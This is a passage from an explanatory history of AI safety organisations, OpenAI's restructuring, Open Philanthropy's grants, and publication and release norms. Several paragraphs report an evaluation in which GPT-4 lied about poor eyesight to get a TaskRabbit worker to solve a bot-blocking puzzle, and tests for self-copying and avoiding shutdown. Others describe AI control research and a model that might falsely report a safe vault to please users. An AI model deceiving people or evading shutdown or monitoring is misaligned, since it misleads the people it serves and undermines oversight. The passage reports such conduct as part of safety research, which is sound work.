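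The institute had already tried some of this. The 2015 research priorities included unemployment, privacy and the possibility that automation would widen inequalities of race, class and gender, and many of the Asilomar principles concern present-day problems. But Baum underestimated the competition for money and attention. A donor who gives $10 million to one cause can't give it to the other, and a newspaper can run only so many articles on AI. Crawford was partly complaining about who received the money and attention, and a shared list of topics didn't resolve that complaint.

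Crawford spoke on the panel about law at Asilomar. Meredith Whittaker, a colleague who shared many of her concerns, also attended. In November 2017 they launched the AI Now Institute in New York to study how AI was already affecting people's rights, jobs and safety.

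## 2015–2022: nonprofits inside and alongside the AI companies

While the Future of Life Institute was persuading AI researchers to study safety, some of its allies decided to build advanced AI themselves. They expected that someone would build it anyway, and that whoever built it first would have the most say over its safety. Other nonprofits stayed outside the companies but worked closely with them. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for much of this work.

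### OpenAI's first promises

OpenAI opened in San Francisco on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The founders thought OpenAI could be that institution because, as a nonprofit, it had no shareholders to satisfy.

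The founders also promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day. In that copy, the founders want to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

Openness was meant to stop one company or government from gaining too much power by controlling the only advanced AI. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that openness made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Many groups would then have similar systems, and the main question would be who controlled them. But if AI could suddenly become superhuman, he argued, publishing the research would help the most careless group, which would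 not stop to check whether its system was safe.

In private, OpenAI's leaders did not expect to stay fully open. Before Musk left in 2018, Ilya Sutskever told him in an email that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had good reason to pick emails that helped its case.

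The emails also show why the founders said their donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others didn't give. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. The $1 billion was a pledge, of which the donors paid only a small part, though Campos and Schiff treat it as a donation.

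### The charter

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to build AGI safely or to help others do so, and said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

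OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. When two laboratories are close to AGI, each has a reason to skip safety tests so that the other doesn't win. If its nearest competitor joined it instead, the leader could slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

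But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. Nobody knows how to measure those odds, and a laboratory that has spent years competing can easily find a reason to doubt its rival. OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out new principles for OpenAI without the commitment to stand aside, as *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) pointed out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This would allow for a pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stand aside for anyone.

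### Investors and the nonprofit's control

In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders calculated how much computing power AGI might require and realised they would need billions of dollars a year. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that this required a for-profit company, but he wanted to own most of it and run it himself, or to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. He had already suspended his quarterly donations. In testimony quoted in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman said OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million.

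OpenAI then announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the mission conflicted with investors' interests. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

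A cap of 100 times their investment would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which it did. A comment on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* estimates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached the cap by the time it was worth $300 billion in 2025. The estimate ignores dilution from new shares, but it gives a rough idea of the timing. OpenAI had already loosened the cap. The comment quotes a 2023 report in *The Economist* that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years.

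In November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors used the board's control of OpenAI to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who dismissed him left the board.

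A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, rather than worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, though people often describe the dispute as a fight between safety and profit. Whatever the directors' reasons, their legal power had little effect once the staff and the main investor opposed them.

OpenAI later considered ending the nonprofit's control. Other nonprofits objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. That month, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it had changed its structure because of intense competition from companies focused on private gain. Ten years earlier, its founders had presented not needing to make a profit as their main advantage.

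In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, board chair Taylor (2025) announced the final arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone*. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its shareholders and its mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and received a stake worth about $130 billion. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring*, this was 26 per cent of the company, compared with Microsoft's 27 per cent, and investors could now earn unlimited returns.

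The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, valued the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. Suppose an early investor's $10 million grew to $5 billion. Under the original cap, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $4 billion, but now the investor keeps everything. The loss depends on how likely such profits are and on whether investors would have kept paying for the computers if the cap had stayed, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

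The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but so far it has given away far less. Fortune (2026) reports that it granted $7.6 million in 2024 and has since pledged $1 billion. Most of its wealth is shares in the company it is supposed to oversee, so it becomes richer when the company grows faster. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, quotes Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asking whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". TIME reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk, but one of the groups thought it was trying to intimidate them.

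Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The law gave him three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed these claims, but an antitrust claim remained open, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal.

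*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) quotes the 2024 version, a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had named the charter's promise to assist a rival and the cap on profits as safeguards against the company's own incentives. Both were gone by the summer of 2026, although OpenAI has said that the mission must always guide decisions about safety.

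### One large donor

Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell, got most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors against funding MIRI, ran Open Philanthropy. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Its interest in AI came partly from the Future of Life Institute. GiveWell's staff paused their study of the subject to attend the Puerto Rico conference, and afterwards tried to interpret the open letter. They reasoned that if the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, GiveWell should worry too, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, the right experts were probably neglecting the problem. GiveWell therefore thought the letter strengthened the case for funding either way.

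Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. By 2023 it had given the field about $330 million, by Campos and Schiff's count. It funded fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, as well as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

The money changed which ideas flourished. Karnofsky and two researchers close to him, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, expected AI to improve gradually and thought that experiments on existing systems could make it safer. MIRI's leaders expected a sudden jump and thought that making AI safe would be much harder. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*), an eighth of what it had recommended for OpenAI that March. Researchers who hoped to live on such grants had a reason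 to choose work that one foundation's staff found promising.

Grantees' funding also depended on what Moskovitz was willing to be associated with. He worried, for example, that research on whether computers could have minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He hoped that more donors would share the expense and the reputational damage. A commenter on *lukeprog's Quick takes* recalls that Good Ventures once approved almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended, but says the relationship later changed and some trust was lost.

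### The $30 million grant

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed a larger arrangement, which it explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). It would give $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week. The foundation expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a laboratory at the forefront would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

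Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships don't show that the reasoning was wrong, but they mean that the people best placed to tell Karnofsky that OpenAI was dangerous were housemates who worked there.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman thought the grant was a mistake. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that people who feared superintelligence had called for work on aligning AI before anyone rushed to make it more powerful, and that OpenAI was doing the reverse. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), he argued that if $30 million was a lot of money for OpenAI, the grant helped a dangerous project to grow. If it was very little, he reasoned, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most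 obviously the approval of the leading funder of AI safety.

Hoffman thought the grant was small because he compared it with the $1 billion pledge. Some of his readers correctly replied that OpenAI had not necessarily received the money it was pledged. If OpenAI's later figures are accurate, the nonprofit raised about $135 million in total, more than a fifth of it from the grant.

Years later, Moskovitz replied to such criticism by considering what would have happened without the grant. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have looked for investors before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. On this view, the grant bought influence and hardly affected the speed of AI development.

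A critic in the same exchange, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive model that attracts investors. The chance of at least one success in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. An extra $30 million raises that chance from zero to about 26 per cent for a laboratory with no other money, and from about 63 to 73 per cent for one that can already afford 100 draws. The gain shrinks as the laboratory gets richer, so the effect of the $30 million depends heavily on how little money OpenAI had.

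Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy. As a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors pay for a good story and smaller signs of progress. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its founders' pledges. Altman's testimony weakens this point, since Musk had suspended his donations and OpenAI missed its fundraising goal by half. The grant probably did matter to OpenAI's finances in 2018, but that doesn't show how much later its models would have appeared without it.

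The benefits are just as hard to measure. Moskovitz recalled that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it is hard to show what one director changed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was later one of the directors who dismissed Altman. Some critics think the foundation's approval mattered more than its money because it encouraged talented people to work at OpenAI. Those people may have made its models safer, more powerful or both.

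Settling the dispute would require knowing who else would have funded OpenAI, who else would have filled the board seat, and whether a somewhat slower OpenAI would have left more time for safety work or just let another company take the lead. No one could answer the last question even with the minutes of every board meeting.

### Safety work that makes AI more powerful

The best-known dispute over capabilities externalities concerns the grant, but research can have them too. Christiano and his colleagues developed a method of training from human feedback that helped turn language models that only continued a text into chatbots that followed instructions. This made the models easier to control and much easier to sell. Christiano's defenders can argue that companies would have found a similar method anyway, though his critics can answer that even a short delay would have been valuable.

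Some groups stopped some of their work because of this concern. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether it had done more to reduce the risks or to speed up AI. They trace much of the disagreement to whether people expect language models to help solve the alignment problem. Those who do want careful companies to keep building better models, while those who expect this to fail think each better model leaves less time to solve the problem, and many of them favour a pause.

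### Alongside the companies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, to agree on good practices for AI and help the public understand it. The Partnership worked mostly on issues such as fairness and transparency in products that companies already sold, whereas MIRI was trying to make a future superintelligence safe. The Partnership brought academics and campaigners into discussions with the companies but could only make recommendations. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

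Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He wanted to change the assumption that programmers should give a machine a fixed goal. In his approach, the machine is designed to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from their behaviour. MIRI also worked on machines' goals, but Russell was in a leading computer science department, where doctoral students could study the subject as part of ordinary AI research.

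One of the centre's results shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, *U*, is unknown. Acting at once has an expected value of E[*U*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and the owner stops it whenever *U* is negative, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than either. For example, if *U* is equally likely to be 10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its own judgement is right, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

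Redwood Research, which Buck Shlegeris and others started in Berkeley in 2021, experiments on current language models. Its founders thought these models already had small versions of the problems that would make later ones dangerous. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI, which doubted that such experiments would reveal how a superintelligence would behave. In an early project, Redwood tried to train a model never to continue a story with someone being injured, then searched for prompts that made it fail. The researchers made failures rarer but did not eliminate them. Redwood later turned to "AI control", which means designing safeguards that work even if the model is trying to get around them. For example, a company might use a weaker model it trusts to check code written by a stronger model it doesn't trust.

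Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Like MIRI, he favored theoretical work, but he looked for methods that would work with the neural networks companies were training. One of the first problems he worked on was how to get a model to report the information it has when a false answer would please its users more. An AI guarding a vault might detect that a thief has tampered with the camera, but report that the diamond is safe because the picture still shows it.

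In 2022 Beth Barnes started a team at the centre to test whether companies' models had dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether it could make copies of itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In one test, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The team concluded that GPT-4 could not yet keep itself running on its own. Later that year the team became an independent nonprofit, METR, which later advised companies on their safety policies. Unlike MIRI, which had tried to predict what a superintelligence would do, METR measures what each new model can do. It doesn't accept payment from companies for its evaluations, but it needs a company's permission to test a model before release.

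## 2018–2026: rules for publishing, reviewing and releasing AI research

Most AI researchers post their papers online quickly, often before any reviewer has read them, and many also share their code. From 2018, nonprofits, conferences and companies tried to add a step before publication in which researchers would consider who else might use their work. The earlier Asilomar principles included both transparency and care about risks, but no guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

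### Misuse and secrecy

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of the previous year's Oxford workshop. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER led the writing, and their co-authors included staff of OpenAI and of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The researchers looked about five years ahead and warned, for example, that criminals who wrote convincing scam emails to one victim at a time might use software to write a different one to each of thousands of people. They advised AI researchers to learn from security researchers, who report flaws privately before publishing them. They also suggested that researchers assess the risks of work in the most worrying areas before publishing it, and that developers let customers use a model over the internet without giving them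 a copy.

The report offered these as ideas to explore, and no laboratory had to adopt them. They spread mainly through the people who wrote the report. Brundage moved to OpenAI that year, and a year later he and two co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, helped announce GPT-2. Oxford and Cambridge deserve only some of the credit for what OpenAI did next, because Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they helped write the report.

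MIRI went much further in November 2018, when its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a new result inside the institute unless they decided that publishing it would do some particular good. MIRI had begun new lines of research in 2017, and Soares worried that an insight into making AI easier to understand could also help someone build it sooner. He also believed his colleagues would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

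Most other safety groups went on publishing. MIRI's secrecy meant that outsiders could no longer check its work, as Karnofsky had wanted to in 2012, and donors had to rely on MIRI's own account of its progress. In December 2020 MIRI told donors that the new research had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Critics might have found the problem sooner if they had seen the work. Secrecy might also have prevented some harm, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

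### GPT-2

OpenAI tried a milder kind of restraint with GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's staff feared people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. They therefore released a small version first and larger ones over the following months, while they and outside partners looked for misuse.

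| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Described the full model, but withheld it along with the training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | Offered larger versions to partners who studied misuse and detection |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months and a model contract for sharing with partners |
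| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model and a tool for detecting its text |

Newspapers wrote that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused the lab of seeking publicity. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made a better objection, that withholding a model could hurt the people trying to defend against it. The team built a similar program, Grover, to write fake news articles. The best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from real ones 73 per cent of the time, while a detector made from Grover was right 92 per cent of the time.

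Others could also get round the delay by reproducing the model themselves. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the full model and would publish it. He held it back after talking with people who worked on AI safety, because he thought researchers should practise restraint before a truly dangerous model appeared. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, which cost about $50,000 in computing.

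In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The staged release had few drawbacks, though, and it let OpenAI wait before releasing the full model, a step that no laboratory can undo.

A survey from September and October 2019 suggests that the critics were fewer than they seemed. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least some questions. Fifty-nine per cent supported a review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact". Eighty-four per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model.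 OpenAI had described its method and withheld the model, which was roughly consistent with these answers. But several of the people who ran the survey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which favoured such reviews, and researchers can more easily support reviews in general than accept a delay to their own papers.

OpenAI never returned to the openness of its first years. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3, a much larger model, only through its own servers, much as Brundage and Avin's group had suggested. This let OpenAI cut off spammers and charge other users for access. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept even the model's size secret. It cited both competition and safety, so it did not have to say which had been decisive.

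### What conferences asked of authors

In February 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced that every paper must include a statement of its "broader impact", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed in 2018 that reviewers require such a discussion. Nonprofits supported the rule but did not cause it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute helped write a guide for authors who did not know how to begin.

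Authors who thought the question didn't apply to their work could say so. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Ethics reviewers looked at 13 papers that year, and the organisers rejected four of them on ethical grounds.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University read a sample of 300 statements. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs, the environment and other topics, but differed greatly in how specific they were and how sure they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and three colleagues, who collected the statements from all the accepted papers, concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and a better incentive to take the task seriously. By then, NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, introduced in 2021, that asked authors whether they had discussed possible harms.

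An impact statement also comes late, after the research is done. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI tried to address this with six recommendations for responsible publication. It advised laboratory heads to review possible harms early in a project and to praise staff who find them. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and discuss its consequences openly, and conferences to review risky papers separately. As before, the Partnership could only recommend, and NeurIPS had started its ethics reviews a year earlier.

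Evidence from another NeurIPS rule suggests that a checklist can change some reporting practices more than others. In 2019 the conference began to ask authors whether they had given enough detail for others to repeat their experiments. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024, and the rise began before any of the conferences had a checklist. At NeurIPS, the share with open code grew by about five percentage points a year both before and after 2019. The share that described the hardware grew by less than one point a year before 2019 and by almost 12 points a year afterwards.

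So the checklist probably got authors to add a fact they used to leave out. But a reviewer can't check a description of possible harms as easily as the name of a computer chip. Coakley and colleagues' figures also show that ordinary researchers became much more open in the same years that some nonprofits were recommending caution.

### Tests before release

The *responsible scaling policy*, which companies wrote for themselves, is the rule that owes most to a nonprofit. Beth Barnes's team, which became METR, helped to develop the idea during 2023. Under such a policy, a company says in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its present safeguards, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests for those abilities as its models improve. If a model has one, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further.

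Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked Barnes's team for its help. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish similar policies. Barnes's team supplied much of the idea and some of the tests, but governments did more to spread the idea, and each company chose its own thresholds.

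The policies have changed what companies do at least some of the time. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not shown that the model could do this. A month earlier OpenAI had changed its own policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its charter had once promised to stop competing with a careful rival, but the new policy allowed it to take more risk because of what a competitor did.

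Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, criticises gaps in the policies, nearly all of which concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Most have no threshold for a model that disadvantages black people in housing or employment, although the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere do cover discrimination. A company could answer that the law already forbids such discrimination. It would be hard to argue that discrimination is too difficult to measure, since researchers have been measuring it for years and have much less experience of testing for loss of control.

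### Openness and restriction

All these rules reflect a dispute about who benefits when researchers publish. In computer security, publishing a flaw usually helps the defenders, because a company can fix its program within days or weeks. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, argued in 2020 that AI research may be different. If a program writes convincing lies, nobody can send people a fix that makes them immune. Publishing also does less harm when attackers would soon have made the discovery themselves. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 suggests that withholding some models delays others from building them by only months.

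Researchers who favour openness reply that people outside the companies can't check work that is kept secret. This is a particular problem for safety research. By Silva's count, 38 per cent of safety papers analyse the inside of a model, which outsiders can do only if somebody publishes a model or gives them special access. Secrecy also makes a careless evaluation hard to tell from a good one when a company reports that its model passed a safety test but releases neither the test nor the model.

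The other complaint is that a few companies gain too much power when they keep the best models to themselves, which was the worry behind OpenAI's early promise of openness. These companies decide who may use the models, who may study them and what counts as misuse. Publishing a model only partly solves this, because few people can afford the computers that the largest ones need.

Supporters and critics of open release often have different cases in mind. Almost nobody objects when a doctoral student posts the code for a small experiment, and few people want a company to publish instructions for making a virus. The two sides disagree mostly about the most capable models, where the answer depends on how soon others could build the same thing and whether defenders could use the time gained by delaying release. MIRI eventually gave up on voluntary restraint and drafted a treaty under which governments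 would ban some AI research.

### Forums, prizes and forecasts

While nonprofits were proposing rules for other researchers, much of the AI safety community worked outside the usual rules for publishing and review. Its members often posted their ideas on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site that opened in 2018, and got comments within hours. A journal editor picks reviewers who may never have heard of the author, whereas on a forum the reviewers are whichever readers choose to comment, most of whom already care about the subject.

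In their ethnography *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral convictions, methods and funding sources, and who agree on what counts as knowledge. They argue that its forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might discover AI safety on a forum, get advice from a charity that recommends it as a career, win a prize for an essay on it and then live on a grant from the foundation that paid for the prize, without ever having to convince someone who doubted that the problem was real.

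This criticism is serious, and it fits what happened to the Singularity Institute when it recruited through Yudkowsky's essays. But an ethnography can show how people came to agree without showing that they are wrong. Machine learning also has closed circles, with a few large conferences and a lot of money from a few companies.

Prizes brought some new people into alignment research. In early 2022, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make a model report the information it has learned. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The centre's researchers judged the entries, so a proposal that rejected their framing of the problem had little chance of winning.

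Forecasting is supposed to supply the feedback that the field lacks, because written predictions can later be checked. The results so far are mixed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in 2025, participants in a public survey were about right on average about AI's test scores, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger error. The median expert on its panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33 per cent on one version of the test.

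The same panel shows how well criticism on a forum can work. In *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding cures for cancer. A reader objected that nobody had asked the experts for that probability. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened. A person could be certain how AI will turn out and still expect 23 per cent of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report. A journal's reviewers might have caught the mistake before publication, but a correction after publication would probably have taken much longer.

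### A code for safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that neither forums nor ordinary peer review is strict enough. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, but safety researchers have to show what it can't be made to do, even by someone deliberately trying, and even if it behaves better when tested. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent on most tests, but in safety research the remaining 0.1 per cent may include a disastrous failure.

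Navaie, of Lancaster University, therefore proposes a code with eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. For any major claim about safety, they would commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it and publish the critics' findings beside their own. They would also keep their data usable by others, maintain a list of what they don't know, and label speculation as speculation.

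As a compromise on secrecy, the code lets researchers withhold dangerous details, but they must list what they are withholding, explain why, offer some way for others to get access, and say when they will reconsider. MIRI's 2018 policy did not even require it to tell outsiders what it was withholding.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four tested for the worst case or for deliberate attacks, and none mentioned an independent check of its main claim. For a trait found in none of *n* papers, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96, which for ten papers is 3.84/13.84, or about 28 per cent. So if the ten are typical, up to about 28 per cent of alignment papers could still include independent checks. Navaie, who had already proposed the code that this gap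 would justify, read the papers alone but plans a larger study with a second reader.

In a separate trial on eight papers, scores under the code had an agreement of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore apply the code fairly consistently, but we can't tell from this whether papers that follow it are more often right. The code would also be expensive to follow. A small group that paid for a hostile replication would publish later than groups that didn't, so Navaie thinks funders, conferences and laboratories would have to act together.

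### Have researchers changed?

AI researchers have become more likely to say that safety research should have a higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers, 15 per cent of those contacted. Seventy per cent of those asked wanted safety research to have a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016 and 68 per cent in 2022. Zhang and colleagues had also found 68 per cent in 2019, so nearly all of the increase came before the NeurIPS statements, ChatGPT and the company policies.

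The Future of Life Institute was most active among AI researchers in those years, from 2016 to 2019, and it may deserve some of the credit. But AI also improved quickly then and received heavy newspaper coverage. The question is also relative, so if the field grows and 70 per cent still want more, they may be asking for more than their colleagues did a few years earlier.

Most respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect donors from effective altruism influenced how the survey framed these questions. Open Philanthropy was one of the survey's two funders. Grace replied that at least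 one survey should ask about existential risk.

The wording of the question does affect the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary people's estimates of the risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. They have better evidence against the suspicion that mainly worried people answered their survey, since only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

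A team at University College London asked a more open question and got very different answers. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 per cent of the number emailed (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who began the survey. Asked what worried them most, only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. Most respondents (87 per cent) thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

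The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still name fake news, which already exists, as the main worry. The London team also warned against making too much of its own number. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team points out that a larger group, 4 per cent in the full results, worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

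O'Donovan and colleagues found little support for restricting publication. Most of their respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and most thought that industry had too much influence over what researchers study. In a 2019 survey, only 22 per cent of respondents thought that researchers must always share a trained model. The two surveys can't be compared directly because their questions were too different, and O'Donovan's team let respondents decide what "open source" meant. Still, the results don't suggest that researchers have come to favour withholding models.

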